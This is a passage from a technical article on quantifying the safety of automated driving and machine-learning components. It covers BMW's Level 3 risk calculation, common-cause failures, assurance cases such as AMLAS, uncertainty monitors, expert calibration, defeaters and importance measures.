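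The 1,000 encounters cannot confirm that the sensors' misses are independent. Even if no two sensors missed the same person during the test, the complete system's results support an estimated failure probability no lower than 1 in 1,002. Any lower estimate depends on assuming independence.

### When one condition affects two sensors

If glare blinds both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000, the system's failure probability rises tenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such encounter.

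Glare can have the same effect without blinding either sensor completely. If it affects 1% of encounters, and each of the two sensors then independently misses one person in ten, both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Each sensor's average miss rate from glare is only one in 1,000, which would look normal in the test. Multiplying the two averages gives 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low.

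Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For redundant hardware they often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects all channels at once. For three channels that each fail with probability q, and a vote of two out of three, the system fails with a probability of about

3 × ((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q = 0.002 and β = 5%, this is again 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so one shared miss in 20 makes the system ten times more likely to fail. The binomial failure rate model is more flexible. It assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each channel has a certain chance of failing in each shock, so a shock may defeat one, two or all three channels.

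Werling and colleagues mention both models but point out that the models' parameters are hard to estimate when failures are rare. A sensor that misses one person in 500 would produce about 100 misses in 50,000 encounters, and with β = 5% only about five of those misses would be shared.

Calculations with fault trees assume that the basic events are independent, which is often untrue of conditions on the road. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), from Bosch, the German Aerospace Center and Fraunhofer, therefore recommend modelling the causes themselves in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others.

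In the paper's example, dense traffic makes one sensor miss more objects and hides objects from a second sensor. The probabilities are invented and give miss rates of 1.5% and 1.2%. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same object with probability 1.83 × 10⁻⁴. The shared influence of traffic and the other dependencies in the network raise this to 1.93 × 10⁻⁴, an increase of only about 6%. Traffic barely changes the second sensor's miss rate, which is 1.4% on an emptier road and 1.6% in dense traffic. A shared condition is dangerous when it makes both sensors much worse, as glare does in the earlier example.

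### Finding the shared influences

BMW's engineers reduce common causes of failure by using different kinds of sensor and training each channel on separate data, but some remain. Radar and lidar can both confuse a stationary object with the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. A system may respond to a steering failure by stopping the car, but on a slippery road the brakes may work badly too.

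The search for such influences begins with factor screening. Specialists list everything that might affect a sensor, such as an object's size or the colour of the lane markings, then run experiments on a test track to find which factors matter. They keep the raw sensor recordings so that they can rerun each experiment with later versions of the software.

How engineers arrange the experiments makes a large difference to what they find. Werling and colleagues return to the vehicle stopped between two lanes and consider four factors that might affect how early a sensor detects it: its sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the automated car and rain. Each factor has a low and a high setting. The engineers first change one factor at a time, running each of five combinations 20 times, and conclude that only offset and speed matter. They then run all 16 combinations six times each. These 96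 runs, four fewer than before, show that the angle also matters and that its effect depends on speed.

The formula that generated the data for this example shows why the first plan failed. Its two terms that involve the angle cancel exactly at low speed but add up to a strong effect at high speed. The first plan changed the angle only at low speed, so more such runs would not have revealed the effect.

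Engineers normally drop factors with weak effects, but they keep a weak factor if it influences several sensors, because it could make them fail together. The next step, dependent performance analysis, connects the remaining factors in the Bayesian network. In the stopped-vehicle example, arrows lead from the vehicle's offset, its angle and the approaching car's speed to the detection distances of all three sensors. Whether the stopped vehicle is a car or a lorry determines its likely mass, which affects the injuries. Engineers can then estimate each connection from whatever data cover it, without needing one dataset that covers every factor.

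### From a late detection to an injury

The framework describes each sensor by a "safety performance variable", which measures how far the sensor departs from its requirement. Here the variable is the distance at which the sensor locates the stopped vehicle accurately enough. Using a distance instead of "detected" or "missed" lets the calculation account for late detections.

The engineers estimate the probability of a complete miss separately. They stage the situation 1,000 times on a test track and apply the same Bayesian formula to each sensor's misses. The published example gives these probabilities as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but the formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. For the other runs, the engineers fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the detection distance from the influencing factors. In the example, the regression explains 48% of the variation, and the simulation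 treats the rest as random noise.

Data from customers' cars show how often each version of the situation occurs. The engineers fit a curve to each quantity, such as how far the stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane. They connect the curves with a copula, a function that describes how strongly quantities vary together. They do this separately for cars (72% of the stopped vehicles) and lorries.

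Once all these values are known for one encounter, the impact speed follows from ordinary mechanics. If the car is travelling at speed v₀ and begins to brake at distance d with deceleration a, it hits the obstacle at

v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

or stops in time if the expression under the root is negative. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It needs 26.3 metres to stop. If the three sensors detect the vehicle at 40, 20 and 15 metres, the second vote for braking comes at 20 metres. The car covers 8 metres before the brakes act, so 12 metres remain and it hits the vehicle at 9.4 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

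The injury model, derived from accident records, estimates the probability of a severe injury from the sudden change in each vehicle's speed. In a simple collision in which the vehicles stay together, the lighter one changes speed more. If a 2-tonne car hits an 18-tonne lorry, the car accounts for nine-tenths of the total change in speed. If the probability of a severe injury is g₁ in one vehicle and g₂ in the other, the probability of a severe injury in at least one of them is g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂.

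### Simulating encounters and adding up the risk

No simple formula gives the average over all possible encounters, so the engineers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a vehicle type, position and speed. It then draws a detection distance for each sensor, based on these conditions, and calculates the impact speed and the probability of injury. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

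Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters and estimate a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The situation arises 0.02 times per hour, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. The rate for human drivers in the same set of examples is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all situations. This situation alone has more than seven times the human rate, so the engineers in the example change the design.

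Late detections cause most of this risk. If the sensors are independent, two of them miss the vehicle completely in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, and these misses account for at most a fifth of the total risk. A fault tree that counted every late detection as a success would leave out the rest.

The engineers repeat the calculation for every hazard scenario, including those in which the car brakes for no reason, and add up the results for each level of injury. Dependence matters less in this sum than within a scenario, where failure probabilities are multiplied and a shared cause can change the result greatly. Average injury rates can be added even if rain makes several scenarios worse at once. If the totals stay below the limits set by the positive risk balance, the calculation supports releasing the system. According to Werling and colleagues, the estimate usually falls as development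 proceeds but occasionally jumps when real data replace an optimistic assumption.

### Sampling rare events

Ordinary random sampling is inefficient for rare events. Estimating a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200 million simulated encounters. That is feasible with the short formulas above, but far too slow if each encounter requires running the car's full software in a virtual world. For such simulations, Werling and colleagues recommend importance sampling or splitting.

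In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then correct the estimate for the difference. Suppose glare occurs in one encounter in 1,000, and the system fails in 1% of those encounters and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 10⁻⁵. In 100,000 ordinary runs, about 100 have glare and one ends in failure, which is too few for a useful estimate. If the engineers put glare in half of the runs, they get about 500 failures. Glare is 500 times as common in these runs as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is still one failure in 100,000 runs, but its standard error is about 4.5% instead of 100%.

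This works only if the engineers know which conditions are dangerous. If the system also fails in a condition that they made rarer in the simulation, most sets of runs will contain no such failure, and the estimate will be too low.

Splitting requires less knowledge of what causes accidents. When a run comes close to an accident, the computer copies it at that point and continues each copy with new random numbers. If one run in 100 brings the car within 10 metres of an obstacle, one in 100 of those within 3 metres, and one in 100 of those to a collision, the collision probability is one in a million. A few thousand runs at each stage can be enough to estimate it.

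Simulating a failure during a long drive, such as losing the lane, poses a different difficulty because most of the drive is uneventful. A discrete-event simulation skips the uneventful hours by jumping from one relevant event to the next.

### What could make the result wrong

The confidence interval of ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ accounts only for sampling error. Simulating ten million encounters would make it ten times narrower but would not correct any errors in the model.

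A scenario missing from the analysis adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is, and no search for hazards is certain to find them all. Koopman (2025), in slides on safety engineering for autonomous systems, objects to safety arguments that rely on "a given operating environment" when that environment keeps changing and nobody has fully defined it. The slides give crashes into an articulated bus and a utility pole as examples. BMW's narrow operating conditions reduce the problem. In the published example, the system does not operate in rain or near construction sites, and its roads have no pedestrian crossings or side streets. But a motorway can still contain lost cargo or a person who has left a broken-down car.

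The simulation can also differ from real driving. The published example assumes that the car stays in the middle of its lane and hits only vehicles that protrude at least a metre into it. BMW's engineers check such simplifications by comparing some of the simulated encounters with the real car's behaviour. They also need a development fleet with the new sensors, because customers' older cars provide data on how people drive but not on how well the new sensors detect obstacles.

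Extreme conditions are the hardest to check because few data points describe them. In the example, the copula has a correlation of 0.24 between how far the stopped vehicle protrudes and its sideways offset. Under this model, both quantities fall in their highest 1% in about one encounter in 2,400. Another model might fit the ordinary data equally well but give a figure of one in 1,000. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the first model predicts an average of 0.4 such cases and the second predicts one, so the data could not show which is right. Extreme random noise in the detection distance is hard to check for the same reason, since 1,000 staged encounters provide little evidence about a deviation that occurs once in a million.

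The calculation also leaves out software bugs. BMW's engineers follow the development methods of ISO 26262 and assume that these make bugs rare enough.

Another objection concerns cause and effect. According to Gansch and colleagues, the network in BMW's framework follows causal relations, but the framework uses it only to calculate correlations. They demonstrate the danger with an invented camera system that misses 5.5% of objects. It misses only 4.8% in bright images, so an engineer might decide to brighten the darker ones. But bright images are usually taken in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. Brightening the darker images raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while adjusting the images towards medium brightness would have reduced it to 5.39%. The objection has less force for BMW's test-track experiments, in which the engineers set most of the factors. It applies more to conclusions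 from fleet data, and Werling and colleagues themselves advise special care when factors in such data are strongly correlated.

The final comparison with human drivers has critics too. Koopman and Widen accept a positive risk balance as one requirement for automated vehicles, but argue that the vehicles must also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable groups. They are not criticising BMW in particular. Shifting risk onto pedestrians is a smaller concern on a motorway than in a city. Negligence is more relevant, because the total risk over all scenarios could meet the limit even if the car often hit stopped vehicles that any attentive driver would have avoided.

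### Monitoring the system after release

BMW protects against errors in the calculation mainly by monitoring the cars in use. If the driver does not take over when asked, or if the system detects a serious fault, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane. According to Werling and colleagues, a team works around the clock to analyse every such stop in the fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster in a region or on a section of road, BMW must switch the system off there immediately, under predefined criteria. Monitoring can also reveal gradual changes, such as other drivers behaving differently around automated cars.

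Counting accidents would be too slow. Suppose 10,000 cars each use the system for 50 hours a year, and the limit for severe and fatal injuries is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A system exactly at this limit would cause one such accident about every 27 years on average, and showing with 95% confidence that it meets the limit would take 80 years without one. Controlled stops are frequent enough to analyse, but they reveal only problems that the car detects. If two sensors miss an obstacle and the car happens to pass it safely, the car does not stop. To find such cases, a manufacturer would have to search the recorded sensor data for near misses.

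Little evidence has been published on how Personal Pilot L3 performed. Werling and colleagues write that all parameters indicate operation "within the expected norms", but they give no hours of use, number of stops or accident figures. This is the manufacturer's own assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the data.

BMW no longer offers the system on new cars. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW introduced the option in March 2024 for €6,000 and dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026, citing limited customer benefit and low demand. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported in November that development continues. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that demand is only part of the explanation and that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to the driver.

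The narrow operating conditions made the risk easier to calculate but made BMW's Level 3 system less useful. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), the system needed expensive lidar and could not drive at normal motorway speeds. Its replacement costs €1,450 in another BMW model and works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver must keep watching the road. Mercedes has also withdrawn its Level 3 system, which worked at up to 95 km/h.

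## Combining numbers and judgement in one safety argument

BMW's risk calculation depended on the engineers' judgement that their list of hazards was complete enough, that staged encounters resembled real ones, and that they had found the conditions that weaken several sensors at once.

An experienced engineer can study a person detector's training data and test reports and conclude that its developers worked carefully. But nobody can tell by inspection whether the detector misses one person in 1,000 or one in 10,000. An assessor therefore needs both numbers and judgement, and a way to see which numbers depend on which judgements.

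### A small assurance case

An assurance case, also called a safety case, presents the safety argument and its evidence together. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which claims branch into sub-claims until every branch ends in evidence. The diagram also has symbols for assumptions, for the context in which a claim holds and for the reasons behind each step (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

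Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera with a trained person detector and also a laser scanner, and either can trigger the brake. If people usually step aside and few contacts cause serious injury, the stopping function may fail in 2 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. The top claim is then "In this hall, the robot fails to stop for a person in at most 2 of 10 million encounters." Five sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
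|---|---|---|
| The team has found the hazards that matter | HAZOP records | No important hazard is missing |
| The shared hardware fails in at most 10⁻⁷ of encounters | Failure-rate calculation | Technicians carry out the scheduled tests |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 29,956 test encounters without a miss | The tests resemble use in this hall |
| The scanner misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 test encounters without a miss | The tests resemble use in this hall |
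| The detector and scanner miss people independently | Design review, tests in dust and glare | No other condition affects both |

The numbers just meet the limit, since 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷. But if some condition blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million, the failure probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, six times the limit. The detector's 29,956 test encounters would have only a 3% chance of including such a case. The calculation therefore depends on a claim of independence that rests mostly on engineering judgement.

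Dong and colleagues combine their HAZOP, fault tree and reliability estimates in a numerical assurance case of this kind. Paterson and colleagues object that such templates lack guidance on how developers can connect the argument to their daily work on data and models.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the guidance that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, starts from the team's daily work. In each of its six stages, the team produces certain documents and uses them to fill in an argument pattern, a template for part of an assurance case.

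| Stage | What the team must deliver |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the system's hazards, design and surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and a check by experts or simulation that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, with reasons; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a record of how the team produced them; checks against the requirements |
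| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test results or formal proofs for every safety requirement, and a log of how the team kept the verification data from the developers |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and results of tests on the complete system |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

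Hawkins and colleagues follow one requirement through the early stages. When a car is 50 metres from a crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The model must therefore draw a rectangle around each person that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits. The data then need labels that mark partly hidden people in an agreed way.

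Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Few teams could photograph them all, so AMLAS requires teams to identify the gaps and explain why the system is still safe, which is a matter of judgement however many images they have collected.

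AMLAS does not specify how low the miss rate must be. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves them to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages carefully but use the wrong target for the miss rate. Paterson and colleagues still list defining precise metrics for a model's safety requirements as an open question.

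Their 2025 version mainly revises the last stage. The team now records its assumptions about the hardware, the software and the inputs the model will receive, and checks the actual platform against them. If developers train a model with one software library but run it in the car with a lighter one that stores the model's parameters less precisely, they must repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. The argument also includes monitoring throughout the system's life. When hospitals used an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the designers had not identified. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

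AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. These programs have no fixed data set, so the third stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead. An independent team writes the verification plan. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle learns to reach its goal without hitting an obstacle. The four data requirements then apply to the simulator, which must reproduce real motion accurately and cover the conditions of use.

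Teams have also applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to one that reports wildfires. These cases show that teams can follow the process, but none compares the safety of the resulting system with that of one developed another way.

### Development rigour and a probability target in aviation

In aviation, the severity of a failure determines both the limit on its probability and a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work. Conventional software receives only the level, but Pai expects future rules to require both for components that contain a trained model.

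Each requirement covers errors that the other doesn't. In Pai's system for detecting No Entry signs, developers could follow every prescribed step and still produce a network that misses the sign in 15% of images, and only a numerical limit would rule this out. If the misses were independent, the system would overlook about 7 signs in 10,000, more than three times its target.

Suppose the network meets its limit, but a programming error in the cockpit software suppresses the alert whenever another warning is active. Pai's fault tree leaves out errors in conventional software, as aviation practice recommends, so the calculated probability would not change. Developers have to find such an error through reviews and tests, and the assurance level determines how thorough these are.

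The probability limit and the required rigour both depend on the severity rating, so pairing them offers no protection if that rating is wrong. For example, if pilots came to rely on the alerts instead of looking for the signs themselves, the "minor" rating of a missing alert would be too low, and both requirements would be too lenient. The industry committees responsible for guidelines on machine learning in aircraft had not published them when Pai wrote in 2025.

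### Adding evidence from operation

A test measures how often a model errs, but the system may detect some of those errors while it is running. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes this in the calculation. The paper develops the fixed-limit criterion of the earlier two-criterion proposal.

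Their invented example is a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car must be at most 0.2%, and they want 99.99% confidence in this. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, testing alone supports the claim if the network misses fewer than 149. Kläs and colleagues then consider four further factors:

- **Use outside the tested conditions.** The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so they assume that the network always fails there. From fleet data and expert opinion, they put the share of such cases at 0.05%.
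- **An uncertainty estimate for each output.** A second program judges how reliable each answer is. If an answer is doubtful, the car can slow down, ask the driver to take over or switch to a simpler, proven algorithm. In the example, the program flags 85 of 200 misses, which supports a claim that it catches at least 30%.
- **A position check.** Half of the cases outside the tested conditions occur outside Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The check therefore catches 49.5% of all such cases.
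- **Wrong labels.** If 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels, each could hide a miss, so they add 0.1 percentage points to the measured miss rate.

The probability of a miss without a warning is then at most

m(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g)

where m is the upper bound on the network's miss rate, s is the share of cases outside the tested conditions, d is the share of misses that the uncertainty estimate catches, and g is the share of outside cases that the position check catches. Setting the result equal to 0.2% gives the highest miss rate that the test may show:

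| Factors in the argument | Highest miss rate, perfect labels | Highest miss rate, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the tested conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus the uncertainty estimate | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus the position check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Suppose the test gives an upper bound of 0.23%, so the network fails on testing alone. With both checks, the probability of a miss without a warning is 0.0023 × 0.6995 + 0.00025, or about 0.19%, so the system passes. But if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the result is 0.26%, and the system fails again. The method can justify a target that testing alone cannot, but it also reveals weaknesses that don't show up in the test result.

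The benefit of the uncertainty estimate is hard to demonstrate for a good network, because there are few misses to test it on. If the network missed only 20 signs and the program flagged 8 of them, the same confidence level would support only the claim that the program flags at least about 8% of misses. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A program that flagged every answer would catch every miss, but the car would keep slowing down or calling for the driver.

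The share of cases outside the tested conditions has to be estimated partly by experts. If the true share were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, then without the position check these cases alone would use up the whole target. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence, but hardly any expert has the experience to say what 99.99% confidence means for such an estimate. Kläs and colleagues also let the share grow over time as roads and signs change, so the argument eventually expires unless someone renews it.

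### Bayesian networks with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

Kläs and colleagues give numerical credit to the position check but not to general detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions, so developers can't measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. One of their examples is SafeML, which compares the inputs a model receives in operation with its training data.

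*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) feeds SafeML's warnings into a Bayesian network, a probability model that can combine measured frequencies with expert estimates and update the result whenever new information arrives.

A small example shows the principle. Suppose tests show that a model misreads 2% of road signs. Experts estimate that a monitor flags 80% of misread signs and 5% of those read correctly. After a flag, the probability of a misreading is

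0.02 × 0.8 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

If the monitor raises no flag, the probability that the sign was misread is about 0.4%. If the monitor catches only 40% of misread signs, the probability of a misreading after a flag falls from 25% to 14%. If it flags half of all correctly read signs, a flag raises the probability only from 2% to about 3%. The false alarm rate therefore matters at least as much as the detection rate.

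Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated a platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow one with a human driver. A neural network reads speed limit signs. SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images of the sign that the neural network identified, and flags the image if a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance. The Bayesian network uses the flag, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle stops relying on the signs and switches to simpler cruise control.

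A flag raised the probability of the critical state from about 4% to 54% when the vehicle was driving at 40 km/h, and to 42% at 90 km/h. In both cases, the critical state became the most likely of the six. The flag could therefore trigger the fallback even when speed and distance looked normal.

The evidence for the method is slight. SafeML flagged eight of the ten cases in the main table, but the neural network had read the sign correctly in two of those eight. The table lists the two unflagged signs as correctly read too, which would mean SafeML raised false alarms on two of four correct readings. But the text describes the unflagged signs as misread, which would mean SafeML missed both errors.

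Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not explain where the Bayesian network's probabilities come from, and one result is implausible. After a flag, a vehicle driving at 90 km/h, above the limit on the sign, has a 3.0% probability of being fully safe, while one driving at 40 km/h, below the limit, has only a 2.4% probability. The four decimal places in the results come from the arithmetic, not from knowledge of the vehicles. The network can show which information would change the assessment, but its percentages are not measured risks.

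### Overconfident experts

An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements they call 90% certain turn out to be true. Many people are overconfident. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right value, but about 40% of the values fell outside them. Engineers may do better in their own field, but they rarely find out whether an estimate of one failure in 10 million was right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

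Overconfidence can undermine a cautious method such as conservative Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, an assessor who was 90% sure of a person detector's quality reached 95% confidence after 830 failure-free demands. If the claims that such an assessor is 90% sure of are true only 70% of the time, the same test justifies only 83% confidence, and reaching 95% takes about 2,330 failure-free demands.

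Structured elicitation aims to reduce such errors. In the Sheffield elicitation framework, one of the methods cited in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), experts first write down their estimates separately, then discuss the differences with a facilitator and agree on a probability distribution. Hawkins and colleagues cite related evidence from a model for eye disease, which made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements about the image labels by discussion instead of majority vote. However, labelling an image is a different task from estimating a probability.

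*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) recommends giving experts frequent feedback on what their answers imply. For example, an expert who estimates that 0.05% of stop signs fall outside the tested conditions could learn that a car passing 20 stop signs a day would meet such a sign about every 100 days. The expert can check that figure against experience more easily than a percentage. But the review lists methods for eliciting dependencies between components as an open area of research, and these dependencies were the weakest part of the warehouse robot's assurance case.

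*Comment* (2007), a reply to a paper on elicitation in system design, objects that people too often use bias as an easy excuse. It adds that recording experts' estimates preserves their knowledge for later projects. Refusing to ask for an estimate still leaves a judgement in the calculation. For example, omitting use outside the tested conditions in effect sets the probability of such use to zero.

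### The search for reasons to doubt

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and they may look only for evidence in its favour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The review found that people working on the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

To counter this bias, a team can search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. For the warehouse robot, they could be:

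- **Rebutting**, which attacks a claim: "The detector misses people who are crouching."
- **Undermining**, which attacks the evidence: "The team recorded all the test encounters in summer."
- **Undercutting**, which attacks a step in the reasoning: "Dust affects both sensors, so multiplying their miss rates is wrong."

Under Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, the team must either refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that the top claim has no support until the team has done this for every defeater.

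Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may not be typical. Reviews, defeaters and checklists were their most common ways to assess confidence. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about methods that calculate a single degree of confidence. Earlier work supports these concerns. When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such calculations, they mostly failed or obtained implausible results.

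This is difficult partly because doubts about different claims can overlap. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the robot's five sub-claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If one possible flaw, such as an unrepresentative test site, causes all the doubts, the chance is 95%. In the worst case, where no two sub-claims can be false together, it is 75%. The assessor can't choose between these figures without knowing how the doubts are connected.

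Resolving 8 out of 10 defeaters does not make a system 80% safe, because either of the remaining two could invalidate the safety argument. A team could also inflate its count by raising ten weak objections and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that teams record defeaters inconsistently, which makes this easier. The paper proposes a standard card that states who raised a defeater, where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. A reviewer could then also examine the objections that the team rejected. The paper tries the cards on two examples but does not yet study whether people who use them find more flaws.

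## Choosing among improvements

An assessment may end with too much remaining risk, or with a doubt that nobody can refute. The developer then has to decide what to change. BMW's engineers face a choice of this kind as soon as they find a hazard, and Werling and colleagues describe three responses:

- **Accept the risk.** The engineers assume that the car always reacts wrongly in the situation. If the injury rate is still only a small fraction of the limit, as with the tree that falls between two cars, they leave the system as it is. They cannot do this for lasting situations, such as following another car, which take up much of the driving time.
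- **Change the product or its operating conditions.** Leaving out automatic lane changes is one example. The engineers must then reassess the hazards, because a change can create new ones.
- **Add a safety requirement.** The system must avoid the dangerous behaviour with a stated reliability. The engineers reserve a provisional share of the overall limit for the remaining risk, and may shift it between hazards later.

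Developers can reduce the risk of an AI function in several ways, which act on different parts of the chain from encounter to injury:

| Means | Effect | Common drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better data or retraining | The model misses fewer people | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
| Second channel, such as a laser scanner | Another sensor detects people the model misses | More false alarms; some conditions affect both |
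| Conventional limiter, such as a cap on steering force | A wrong output does less harm | It also restricts some correct actions |
| Monitor with a safe fallback | The system stops or slows when the model seems unreliable | Unnecessary stops |
| Lower speed | Fewer collisions and milder injuries | Less work done per hour |
| Narrower operational design domain | Fewer dangerous encounters | The system is less useful |

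ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for British nuclear inspectors, ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it. It also ranks engineered protection above rules for staff, so a fence that keeps people out of an aisle ranks above a sign.

### Which part of the system to improve

Engineers who have drawn a fault tree can calculate how much each event in it contributes to system failure. Birnbaum's measure, from 1969, is the rate at which the system's failure probability Q changes with the probability qᵢ of one event:

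Birnbaum(i) = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = Q(if i occurs) − Q(if i does not occur)

The risk reduction worth (RRW) compares the present system with one in which the event never occurs:

RRW(i) = Q ÷ Q(if i does not occur)

Rausand, in *Component Importance*, warns that the literature does not define such measures consistently. Some versions of the RRW subtract 1 from this ratio.

The safety argument for the warehouse robot with a person detector and a laser scanner provides an example. Suppose that dust blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million:

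| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware fails | 10⁻⁷ | about 1 | 1.09 |
| Detector misses a person | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.09 |
| Scanner misses a person | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 |
| Dust blinds both sensors | 10⁻⁶ | about 1 | 6 |

The robot fails to stop in 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters. A perfect detector would reduce this by a twelfth, and eliminating the dust problem by five-sixths. If the engineers had left dust out of the tree, the other three events would each have had an RRW of 2, and improving the detector would have looked worthwhile.

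Birnbaum's measure alone is a poor guide to spending because it depends only on the rest of the system. The scanner misses ten times as many people as the detector, but the detector has the higher value. A detector miss is dangerous when the scanner also misses, which happens in one case in 1,000. Rausand shows that when either of two components is enough to keep the system working, the more reliable one always has the higher value. Multiplying Birnbaum's measure by the event's probability corrects for this and gives the improvement potential, which is how much Q would fall if the event never occurred. This potential is 10⁻⁷ for both sensors.

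Nobody can build a perfect detector, so Rausand also defines a "credible" improvement potential, based on the best component realistically available. If the best available detector misses half as many people, it reduces the robot's failure probability by one twenty-fourth.

Birnbaum's definition assumes independent components, so dust needs its own row in the table. Once engineers have the Birnbaum values, the other measures take little extra work. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) lists several that software can derive from those values. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates for all components and then collecting good data only for the important ones.

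### Local and global sensitivity analysis

Importance measures treat each event as something that happens or doesn't. A simulation like BMW's also contains speeds, distances and thresholds, and engineers use sensitivity analysis to study their influence.

In local sensitivity analysis, engineers change one input slightly, run the model again and divide the change in risk by the change in the input. This takes few runs and suits quantities the engineers can set, such as a braking threshold. For an uncertain input, they can multiply this ratio by the input's spread, but this works only if risk changes roughly linearly with the input.

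Local sensitivity often doesn't show the effect of a larger change. In the earlier braking example, the car starts to react 20 metres before the obstacle. At 13 metres per second it stops with 1.4 metres to spare, so the local sensitivity of the impact speed to the car's speed is zero. At 14 metres per second it hits the obstacle at 3.7 metres per second.

Global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of every input. Engineers can plot the simulated encounters and look for patterns, or calculate how much of the variance in the result Y comes from an input X:

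S(X) = Var(average of Y for each value of X) ÷ Var(Y)

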